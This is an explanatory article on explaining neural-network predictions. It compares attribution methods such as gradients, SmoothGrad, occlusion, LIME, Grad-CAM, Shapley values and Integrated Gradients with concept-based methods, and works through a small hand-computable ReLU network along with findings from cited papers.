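# Relevance Scores and Concept Mapping as Explanations of Neural Networks

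## What an explanation of a prediction can be about

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets from examples. The function may take the pixels of a photograph and return a score for "dog", or take the start of a sentence and return a score for every word that could come next. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at each step of the calculation, but there are usually millions or billions of steps, and reading them gives a person almost no idea why one photograph got a high score and another did not. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain why a network produces the results it does.

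Many explanations of predictions come from attribution methods or concept-based methods. Attribution methods give each piece of the input a relevance score, a number meant to measure how much that piece mattered for the output. People usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the input image. Concept-based methods link properties that people can name or recognise, such as "striped", to the numbers that the network computes between input and output.

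Attribution goes back at least to the 1990s, since *Less is More* (2024) cites a paper from 1995. It spread with the deep image classifiers of the 2010s, through saliency maps in 2014 and layer-wise relevance propagation in 2015. The concept family grew out of interest in what the units inside a network learn to represent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces this interest from Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1986 to the "probing" studies of the 2010s, which tested what information a layer's numbers contain. Concept activation vectors followed in 2018.

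### A network small enough to work by hand

The input to a network is a list of numbers called features. In a greyscale photograph, each feature is the brightness of one pixel. In a language model, the natural features are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network first turns each token into a list of numbers.

The basic operation in a neural network is a weighted sum, which multiplies each feature by a number called its weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. A weighted sum on its own is the linear model of ordinary statistics. It hardly needs explaining because, as *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) points out, its weights directly show how important each feature is for all inputs at once.

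A network computes several weighted sums side by side and passes each one through a nonlinear function. A very common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative number with zero. So ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. A weighted sum together with its ReLU makes a unit, or neuron, and the units that work side by side make a layer. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. (Textbooks such as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) sometimes separate the "pre-activation", before the ReLU, from the "post-activation" after it. "Activation" with no prefix means the number after the ReLU.)

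Here is a complete network with two features, one hidden layer of two units, and one output:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2)
f  = 2·h1 − h2
```

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the first hidden unit computes 1 + 2 = 3, which is positive, so h1 = 3. The second computes 3 − 2 = 1, so h2 = 1. The output is f = 2·3 − 1 = 5. This computation from input to output is called the forward pass. In *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, Ye (2026) writes a network with one hidden layer as a sum of terms a·σ(w·x + b), one per hidden unit, where σ is the nonlinear function. In the small network, σ is ReLU, the hidden weights w are (1, 1) and (3, −1), the output weights a are 2 and −1, and every bias b is zero.

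The ReLUs make even this toy network awkward to explain. Without them, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum, f = −x1 + 3·x2, and those two weights would fully describe the network. With them, this formula holds only while 3·x1 is larger than x2. At x1 = 1, x2 = 4, the sum inside h2 is −1, so h2 = 0. The output is now 2·5 = 10, and for small changes around this new input the network follows f = 2·x1 + 2·x2. Increasing x1 therefore raises the output here, although it lowered the output at the old input.

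A classifier has one output like f for each class. These raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, as *Unraveling the Hessian* (2024) sets out for ReLU networks. A language model does the same with one logit for each token in its vocabulary. If f = 5 is the logit for "cat" and the only other class has a logit of 3, softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.88. If the other logit rose to 5, that probability would fall to 0.50 even though f stayed the same. An explanation of the probability therefore has to account for the other classes, which is a reason to explain the logit instead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, takes the logit of one chosen class as the quantity to explain.

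The last term to define is the gradient. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes by a very small amount and the others stay fixed. In the small network, raising x1 from 1 to 1.01 changes h1 to 3.01 and h2 to 1.03, so f drops from 5 to 4.99, a rate of −1. Raising x2 from 2 to 2.01 instead increases f to 5.03, a rate of 3. The gradient at this input is therefore (−1, 3), which matches the weights in the collapsed formula. At x1 = 1, x2 = 4, the gradient is (2, 2).

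Nudging features one at a time would be slow for an image with a hundred thousand pixels. Backpropagation finds the rate of change for every feature in one pass, starting at the output and multiplying rates backwards, layer by layer. Gradient-based attribution methods use it to find how a logit changes with each input feature, just as training uses it to find how the error changes with each weight.

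### Where the network looked and what it recognised there

"Why did the network give this output?" can mean at least two things. One is "Which parts of the input mattered?", which researchers often shorten to "where". For a single prediction, an attribution method produces what Sarpong and Commey describe as a vector of credit or blame, with one number per feature. In the small network, that means finding a number for x1 and a number for x2 that in some sense account for the output of 5.

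It can also be a question about what the network recognised in those parts, and then the answer has to involve the hidden units. Suppose x1 and x2 are the brightness of a left and a right pixel. Then h1 measures how bright the pair is overall, and h2 is above zero only when the left pixel is more than a third as bright as the right one. Someone who knows this can describe the output of 5 as "a bright pair, with a small deduction for the left pixel", which no pair of scores for x1 and x2 can express.

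*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that sorts photographs of faces into age groups. The paper shows three faces, which the network placed in the groups 3–7, 25–32 and 60 and over. The heatmaps for all three mark the region of the eyes. They correctly show that the eyes mattered, but not how the network told a child from a pensioner. The important hidden units responded to different features in each face. Large irides and round eyes counted towards 3–7. For the face placed in 25–32, the features were a larger visible area of sclera (the white of the eye) and more pronounced eyebrows. For the oldest face, they were heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids, tear sacs and a large nose.

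These descriptions are human interpretations of what seemed common to the images in which a given unit mattered a great deal, and another person might have chosen other names. An explanation's faithfulness, meaning its agreement with what the model computes, must be tested separately. Even if one distrusts the names, the heatmaps are still ambiguous, because they gave the same result, "eyes", for three different age groups.

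Achtibat and colleagues report that attribution maps for a bird classifier almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the bird. For a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker, the map highlighted a black eye and a red stripe but did not show whether the network had used their colour, their shape or both.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) prints two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two look nearly identical. Rudin attributes this to such maps tending to highlight edges whatever the class, and she objects to publishing maps only for the correct class, because readers then can't notice the problem. One photograph can't show how common the problem is, but it does show that a sensible-looking map for the right answer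 is weak evidence that the network's answer rests on sensible grounds. Rudin grants that a map can still help show which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

"Where" does not settle "what" partly because the number for each input can be a total over several routes through the network. In the small network, the rate of 3 for x2 combines two routes. Raising x2 by one unit adds 2 to the output through h1 and another 1 through h2, because x2 lowers h2 and h2 counts against the output. For x1 the two routes have opposite effects, +2 through h1 and −3 through h2, and the total of −1 hides both. A heatmap shows a total of this kind for every pixel, over a vast number of routes. This is what Achtibat and colleagues mean when they describe an attribution map as a superposition of many processes inside the model. *Less is More* similarly objects that a single map is hard to interpret because it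 groups independent concepts together.

For text, Barez and colleagues explain what they mean by a concept with the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the side of a river, depending on the sentence. A relevance score for the token "bank" shows that the token mattered, but not which of the two meanings the model detected.

Concept-based methods explain a prediction in terms of concepts instead of individual pixels or tokens. *From Features to Actions* (2026) observes that scores for thousands of separate pixels or tokens are often hard to interpret, and that concepts put the explanation into terms people already use. The method must first find the concept inside the network, commonly as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts,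 and stress that it need not have a natural human description. A network may well rely on a regularity that nobody has a word for, which a list of named concepts would miss.

### One prediction or the model in general

Each of the three faces got its own explanation. Such explanations are local. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) describes a local explanation as one that accounts for the prediction on a single input by the model's behaviour only in a neighbourhood of that input. A global explanation describes trends in the model's behaviour overall, or over a group of inputs such as all photographs of zebras.

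Both local and global explanations are easy to write down for the small network. "At x1 = 1, x2 = 2, a little more x1 lowers the output" is local. The gradient there, (−1, 3), is also local. With x1 held at 1, the neighbourhood where it applies extends up to x2 = 3, where h2 reaches zero. For non-negative inputs, a global explanation is "f equals −x1 + 3·x2 whenever 3·x1 exceeds x2, and 2·x1 + 2·x2 otherwise". The two hidden units give only two cases here, but a realistic network has far too many to list, so global explanations of real models are summaries that leave things out.

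Heatmaps seem to be typically local explanations, and mappings of concepts to internal features typically global ones. A heatmap is computed for one image, whereas a unit that responds to stripes presumably does so in every image. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* cites the well-known question of how sensitive the prediction "zebra" is to the presence of stripes, which concerns the class as a whole. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of concept methods, goes too far in calling heatmaps "inherently" local and concept mappings "inherently" global. Averaging relevance scores over a dataset gives a global summary, and one can ask what part a concept played in a single prediction, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the faces.

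Knowing which concepts a network has learned does not show which of them it used on a particular image, which is a reason to explain both at once. In the small network, h2 always means the same thing, but it lowers the output by 1 at x1 = 1, x2 = 2 and contributes nothing at x1 = 1, x2 = 4. Research on language models has a similar division. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes early work that estimated which tokens most influenced one prediction, and parallel global research on what linguistic knowledge a model encodes and in which layers.

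### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

The explanations discussed so far are post hoc, meaning that they are produced after the network has been trained. The alternative is to build a model that a person can follow in the first place. Sarpong and Commey distinguish interpretability from attribution. They use interpretability to mean how well a person who knows only how a model is built can predict what it will do, check it or change it. Attribution is the much narrower task of dividing one prediction among its features.

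Rudin argues that people should give up on post-hoc explanation for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. She reasons that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equal to that model, so nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and a user cannot tell where. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate the scores of a tool that doesn't. She adds that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

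Rudin uses "explanation" for a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of the original's behaviour, and her argument from imperfect imitation concerns such models. It does not apply to a gradient, which does not imitate the network. The rates −1 and 3 are exact facts about the small network at one input, and they mislead a user only if read as the answer to a different question. Her husky and flute examples apply better to the two families, since they show that an explanation can be correct and still leave out too much to be useful. The COMPAS comparison concerns a short table of meaningful facts about a person. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she holds that designers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

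One attempt to do so is the concept bottleneck model, which must route its computation through concepts that people chose beforehand. Barez and colleagues report that such models often lose accuracy when the chosen concepts don't capture enough, and that newer versions regain accuracy by letting extra information through the bottleneck, some of which nobody can interpret. They also doubt that the approach suits searching for unknown failures, because people have to specify the concepts in advance. Achtibat and colleagues object that inherently explainable models in general need special architectures, data, labels or training, and don't help explain the ordinary networks that people already use.

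## Sensitivity, removal effect and share of the output

Researchers use "relevance" for at least three different quantities. Sensitivity is the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly. A removal effect is how much removing the feature lowers the output. A share of the output is the part that a method credits to the feature, with all the shares adding up to the whole output. These quantities can differ on which feature matters most, and even on whether a feature counts for or against the output. The small network from the previous section shows this.

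### One input, several scores

At x1 = 1, x2 = 2, the output is 5 and the gradient is (−1, 3), so by sensitivity x1 counts against the output. Removal effects require one more decision. A network can't run with a number missing, so something has to stand in for the removed feature. This stand-in is the feature's baseline. With zero as the baseline for both features, the outputs are:

```
f(1, 2) = 2·3 − 1 =  5    both present
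f(0, 2) = 2·2 − 0 =  4    x1 removed
f(1, 0) = 2·1 − 3 = −1    x2 removed
f(0, 0) = 2·0 − 0 =  0    both removed
```

Removing x1 lowers the output by 1 and removing x2 lowers it by 6, so by this measure x1 counts in favour of the output, even though its gradient is −1. Both results are correct. If x2 stays at 2 while x1 rises from 0 to 1, the output first climbs at a rate of 2, from 4 to about 5.33. At x1 = 2/3 the unit h2 switches on, and the output then falls at a rate of 1 to 5. The gradient is the slope at the end of this path, whereas the removal effect is the difference in output between its two ends.

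Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value, which gives (−1, 6) here. It estimates the removal effect by assuming that the rate stays constant as the feature goes to zero. The estimate is exact for x2, whose rate does stay constant, but has the wrong sign for x1, whose rate changes. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that the removal effect is the feature's value times its average rate between zero and that value. The rate for x1 is 2 over the first two thirds of the way from zero and −1 over the last third, which averages to 1.

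The same paper has a good example of why one would multiply the gradient by the input. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, multiplying the gradient by these amounts attributes $105,000 of the final capital to the first and $10,000 to the second. Which investment ranks higher depends on whether the person wants to know what to change or where the final capital comes from.

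*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models, using "saliency" for a word's effect on the prediction and "sensitivity" for the gradient. These terms are awkward because a "saliency map" of an image is usually a plain gradient map. For text, gradient times input multiplies each number in a token's representation by the gradient for that number, then adds up the products to get one score per token.

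Multiplying by the input also gives every black pixel a score of zero if black is coded as 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the map could then never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Removing pixels by painting them black has the same problem, since it leaves a black ball unchanged.

### Why the removal effects do not add up

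The removal effects in the small network sum to 7, although removing both features lowers the output by only 5, from 5 to 0. The sums differ because the features interact. Removing x1 lowers the output by 1 when x2 is present, but raises it from −1 to 0 when x2 is already gone. Since x1 adds no single amount, dividing the output of 5 between the features requires a rule.

Such a rule is usually required to satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores sum to the output minus the output at the baseline. Gradient times input satisfies it here, since −1 + 6 = 5, but only because every bias in this network is zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that completeness alone leaves infinitely many solutions, because there is one prediction and many unknown scores. In this example, (−1, 6), (0, 5) and (2.5, 2.5) all sum to 5. Shapley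 values and Integrated Gradients are two ways of choosing among the solutions.

No pair of scores can match every removal in the table above, because the scores would have to be 1 and 6 and also sum to 5. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for the five methods they compare, the scores match the effect of removing each possible set of features only if the model behaves linearly. These methods include occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

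Both the gradient and the removal effect can also miss a feature's importance altogether. An example is the function min(1, x1 + x2), which adds two features and caps the result at 1. It could describe a car detector that needs only one of two headlights. At x1 = 1, x2 = 1, the output is 1. A small change in either feature leaves the sum above the cap, so the gradient and gradient times input are both (0, 0). Removing either feature alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output doesn't change and both removal effects are zero. Yet removing both features lowers the output to 0. This problem is called saturation. The function treats the features identically, so the obvious shares are one half each, but neither measurement gives these shares.

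Something similar seems to happen in real networks. Ancona and colleagues deleted pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in the order of their scores. The pixels ranked highest by single removal changed the output more at first, but after about 20 deletions, those chosen by Integrated Gradients had changed it more. This example is only one image, but the paper also compares summed scores with the effect of deleting random sets of pixels or words, over a thousand inputs per dataset. In all these experiments, the scores from single removals became steadily worse predictors as the sets grew.

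### Gradient maps and SmoothGrad

The simplest attribution method for images displays the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the preprint behind the saliency maps of 2014, computes it with a single backward pass from the logit of the chosen class. Each colour pixel has three gradient values, for red, green and blue, and the method keeps the largest absolute value. The resulting map shows which pixels would change the score fastest if altered slightly. An attacker needs this information to fool a classifier with an almost invisible change, but it is a less natural explanation of why the image got its score.

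Dropping the sign removes the distinction between evidence for a class and evidence against it, but Smilkov and colleagues found that it made maps of ordinary photographs clearer, possibly because the sign depends on the background. For example, brightening a ball might raise the score for "ball" against a dark background and lower it against a bright one. They suggest keeping the sign for handwritten digits that are always white.

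Gradient maps tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over places that seem unrelated to the object. The network may depend on those pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues propose that the noise arises because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. They gradually changed one image into another that looked identical to a person. The gradient values for a single pixel changed considerably along the way, although the network classified every image correctly.

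Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps:

```
SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient(x + noise_i)
```

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise of about 10–20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 copies. The average gradient over these copies describes how the score responds to small changes around images like this one, which differs slightly from the gradient at the image itself and depends on the amount of noise. In the small network, the gradient is (−1, 3) on one side of the line 3·x1 = x2 and (2, 2) on the other. If the input is on the first side and one noisy copy in ten lands on the other, SmoothGrad returns (−0.7, 2.9). If one in three does, the score for x1 is zero.

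Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and judged the SmoothGrad maps more coherent than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. They acknowledge that they had no correct maps for comparison. A cleaner map is easier to read, but a person's preference for it is poor evidence that it reflects the network's computation more accurately. Averaging also does not solve saturation, because the average gradient is still zero if the output is flat throughout the neighbourhood.

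### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion measures removal effects directly. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version by Zeiler and Fergus in which a grey patch covers one part of the image at a time, and the map shows the probability of the correct class for each position of the patch. The result is easy to understand because it shows how much worse the prediction would be if that part of the image were grey. Tracking the logit instead of the probability would keep the scores of other classes from affecting the result.

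The map depends heavily on the size of the patch. In Ancona and colleagues' maps of one photograph, only the larger patches pick out the main subject. Saturation is one reason to expect this. In the earlier example, covering one headlight has no effect, while covering both takes the output to zero. Removal can also be slow, since every position needs its own forward pass, and some methods take hours for one image. Wang and colleagues add that removal itself damages the image. A grey square is unusual in a photograph, so part of the drop in output may come from the square rather than from the loss of what it covers.

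LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes many parts of the input at once. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) first divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels ("superpixels") in an image. They then delete random subsets of the words, or grey out random subsets of the patches, and run the model on each altered input. They fit a linear model that predicts the original model's output based on which parts are present. The fit gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original and uses only a limited number of parts, such as ten superpixels. Each part's coefficient in the linear model is its score.

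The table above gives the small network's output for all four combinations of present and absent features. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit is −0.5 + 0·x1 + 5·x2, where x1 and x2 are now 1 for "present" and 0 for "absent". If the combination with both features removed gets almost no weight, because it is furthest from the original, the fit becomes −2 + 1·x1 + 6·x2, and the coefficients of x1 and x2 are their removal effects. The score for x1 can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on how quickly the weighting falls off with distance. LIME's scores describe the average effect of a part's presence among altered versions of the input, and the user decides which versions count as near.

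Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. For one post, the words LIME marked as important included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This classifier was not a neural network, but LIME also works on neural networks because it needs only a model's inputs and outputs.

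"Why Should I Trust You?" acknowledges two limits of LIME. A list of present and absent patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model responds to a tint over the whole image. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear fit will be accurate, although the user can measure the error on the altered inputs. Rudin's objection to separate explanatory models applies fully to LIME's linear fit.

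### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses activations inside the network to find important regions of the image. It suits image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which apply the same small weighted sums at every position in the image. Each sum produces a grid of activations called a feature map. A layer has many feature maps, and one might respond to stripes and another to round edges. Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its activations reflect larger patterns but still correspond to positions in the image.

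Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, calculate how fast the logit of the chosen class changes with each activation in the layer. Averaging these rates over all positions of a feature map gives the map one weight. Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, each times its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

```
weight_k  = average over positions of (rate of logit with respect to map_k)
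Grad-CAM  = ReLU( Σ weight_k · map_k )
```

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with weights 2 and −1. At a position where their activations are 3 and 1, the total is 2·3 − 1 = 5. Where they are 0 and 2, the total is −2, which Grad-CAM sets to zero. The heatmap therefore marks positions where the layer's activations favour the class and omits those where they count against it.

This is close to gradient times input, but with hidden activations instead of pixels. In networks where the logit is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, the totals before the final ReLU are true shares of the logit, because they add up to it over all positions, apart from any bias. In other networks, the weights are only a linear approximation to the layers that follow.

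On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture for both. The Grad-CAM maps also resembled occlusion maps but took a tiny fraction of the computation. When the researchers used heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in the ImageNet photo collection, the best guess was wrong 56.5% of the time with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradients. This test measures how well a map locates the object, but a network may base its prediction on something next to the object. The maps are also coarse, with 14 × 14 cells in the networks tested, so a bright patch over the cat does not show whether its stripes or its ears mattered.

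### A test on a system with known equations

For most networks, nobody knows what the right scores would be. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026, submitted to a journal) avoids this problem by using the Lorenz-63 system, a standard example of chaos in weather research. The system consists of three equations from 1963 for three changing quantities, x, y and z. Its path traces two lobes like the wings of a butterfly, and a tiny change near the crossing between them can decide which lobe the path enters next.

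The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect. They then computed three sets of reference scores from the equations alone. The first contains the true sensitivities of the forecast to x, y and z. The second multiplies those sensitivities by the current state, as gradient times input does. The third averages the sensitivities along a path from the mean state, as Integrated Gradients does. The researchers compared these reference scores with the scores from seven methods applied to the network: plain gradients, gradient times input, three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

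The methods fell into three groups, each with its own reference. When signs counted, plain gradients had almost no correlation with gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation (−0.08 to 0.02). When signs were ignored, every method except one version of relevance propagation had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with its matching reference, compared with only 0.19 to 0.33 for a mismatched one. Some of this is built in, because each reference uses the same formula as its group, with the true rates in place of the network's. But the experiment also measures the gap, which is large enough that someone who reads a sensitivity as a contribution can be almost completely wrong, even with three inputs and a very accurate network.

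Sensitivity to x and y peaks at the crossing between the lobes, because small changes in them have large consequences. But x and y are close to zero there, so gradient times input gives them low relevance scores. Zero is also a questionable baseline for this system, because the path never visits that state in the original units. If the user first rescales the inputs so that their averages are zero, the same formula measures departures from the average state.

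The network's scores were furthest from the references inside the lobes, where its forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues suggest that errors grow slowly there, so a network can predict the system's next state well without having learned accurately how that state depends on x, y and z. Plain gradients, at least, did not introduce the mismatch, since they are the exact rates of change of the network's own output. Near the crossing, the network's forecasts were worse but its sensitivities followed the true ones more closely, which Higgs and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned the dynamics there.

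## Shapley values and Integrated Gradients

Economists have long studied how to split a joint cost among the people who share it. If two towns build one reservoir, the amount each town adds to the cost depends on whether the other town's demand has already been counted. The same problem arises in dividing a network's output among its features, because the amount x1 adds to the small network's output depends on whether x2 is present.

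Both of the main rules for dividing an output exactly come from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley published the first in 1953, and in 1974 he and Robert Aumann published a version for quantities that vary continuously. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies Shapley values to a model's features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients, which applies the 1974 rule to a neural network.

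### Averaging over orders

To compute a Shapley value, start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much each step changes the output. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With d features there are d! orders:

```
Shapley_i = (1/d!) · Σ over orders [ v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i) ]
```

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in the set S are present. The small network has two orders. With the baseline (0, 0) and the four outputs from the previous section, they give:

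```
order           points                        x1 adds    x2 adds
x1 then x2      (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,2)           −1          6
x2 then x1      (0,0) → (0,2) → (1,2)            1          4
average                                          0          5
```

The Shapley values are therefore (0, 5). They satisfy completeness because the changes along each order sum to the total change of 5, so their averages do too.

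### Averaging along a straight line

Integrated Gradients moves all the features at once, in a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x, and averages the gradient on the way:

```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫ from t=0 to 1 of [ rate of f for feature i, at x' + t·(x − x') ] dt
```

The integral is the average rate for feature i along the line, so the score is this average times the change in the feature. A removal effect has the same form, but the average is taken along a path where only feature i changes.

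In the small network, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 2) consists of the points (t, 2t). The sum inside h2 is 3t − 2t = t, which is positive at every point after the start, so h2 stays on and the gradient is (−1, 3) at all of those points. The scores are 1·(−1) = −1 and 2·3 = 6, which sum to 5. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this sum equals the total change in the output, since the scores add up its rates of change along the path.

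These are the scores for the small network at x1 = 1, x2 = 2, with (0, 0) as the baseline:

| Score | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Removal effect | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1 | 6 | 5 |

Integrated Gradients matches gradient times input here because the network has no biases. Scaling the whole input up or down then never switches a unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along any line from zero. The two methods no longer match when the network has biases, as the saturation example below shows.

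Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have the same total but give different values for x1. The difference comes entirely from h2, since both methods divide h1, which is 3, into shares of 1 and 2. For h2, which is 1, Integrated Gradients gives (3, −2), because on the straight line h2 always rises at a rate of 3 with x1 and falls at a rate of 1 with x2. The Shapley calculation also uses the point (0, 2), where the sum inside h2 is −2 and the ReLU sets it to zero. From there, switching on x1 raises h2 by 1 instead of 3. Averaging over both orders gives (2, −1) for h2. Since f = 2·h1 − h2, the Shapley values are 2·(1, 2) − (2, −1) = (0, 5).

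Each method therefore ignores much of the function. For example, g = −x1 + 2·x2 + x1·x2 equals f at all four points in the Shapley calculation, so its Shapley values are also (0, 5), however much the two functions differ elsewhere. But their gradients differ along the straight line, and Integrated Gradients gives (0, 5) for g and (−1, 6) for f. Integrated Gradients, in turn, ignores any change to f away from that line.

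### Saturation, and two cases where the methods differ

Both methods solve the saturation problem from the previous section, where each feature of min(1, x1 + x2) had zero gradient and zero removal effect at (1, 1). Whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.5. Along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both partial derivatives are 1 until the halfway point, where the sum reaches 1, and 0 after that, so Integrated Gradients also gives (0.5, 0.5). The function equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), and its biases are why Integrated Gradients no longer matches gradient times input.

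The agreement depends on the two features having equal values. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the methods on min(x1, x2), with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3). Shapley values split the output of 1 evenly, since neither feature raises the output alone. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to x1, because x1 is the smaller feature everywhere between the baseline and the input, so only x1 limits the output. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right. If a factory needs one engine and one chassis per car, and has one engine and three chassis, it is true both that each part was necessary and that only more engines would have helped.

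The straight line can also make the scores unstable. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a common class of functions for which the scores may be hypersensitive to the input. An extreme example is max(x1, x2) with a baseline of zero. At (1.01, 1), x1 is larger along the whole line and gets a score of 1.01, while x2 gets zero. At (1, 1.01), the scores are reversed, although the output is 1.01 in both cases. At exactly (1, 1), the scores are undefined because the line runs along the kink, where the gradient does not exist. Between the first two inputs, the Shapley values change only from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.51).

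### Five axioms

In this literature, an axiom is a property that every acceptable attribution method should have. Completeness and linearity are two examples. Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The calculation that split f into h1 and h2 relied on linearity.

The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any feature that the function does not depend on. Symmetry requires equal scores for two features if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline. Implementation invariance requires identical scores for two networks that compute the same output for every input, even if their weights and layers differ. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that explanations should not differ just because training happened to reach different weights for the same function.

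With a fixed baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy all five axioms. Plain gradients satisfy linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance, but not completeness. Removal effects also violate completeness. Layer-wise relevance propagation satisfies completeness by construction but can violate implementation invariance.

Further axioms separate the two methods. Lundberg and Lee add consistency, which requires that if a feature's effect on the output is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its score is also at least as large. Each feature has the same effect in f as in g for every set of other features present, so its scores for the two functions must be equal. Shapley values meet this requirement, but Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of −1 for f and 0 for g.

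Integrated Gradients satisfies the proportionality axiom, but Shapley values do not. The axiom requires that when the output depends only on the sum of the features, their scores are proportional to their values. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives (0.25, 0.75) and Shapley values give (0.5, 0.5). If the features were dollars from two investors, the first split would look fairer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) use this investment example in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, but admit that the axiom seems at first glance more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

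### What "unique" means

Shapley proved that his values are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry. The small network shows how the proof works. Its four outputs are the sum of three simpler tables: −1 whenever x1 is present, 4 whenever x2 is present, and another 2 when both are. In the first table, x2 makes no difference, so it gets zero by the dummy axiom and x1 gets −1 by completeness. By the same reasoning, x2 gets all 4 in the second. In the third, the features are interchangeable, so each gets 1 by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, the only possible values for the whole network are the sums (−1 + 1, 4 + 1) = (0, 5).

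Yet Integrated Gradients satisfies axioms with the same names and gives (−1, 6). The results can differ because Shapley's axioms apply to the table of outputs for each set of present features, while the axioms for Integrated Gradients apply to the function itself. Shapley's theorem shows that, given such a table and his idea of fairness, there is only one fair way to divide the change in output among the features. It does not show that the table is the right summary of the network, or which baseline to use when computing it.

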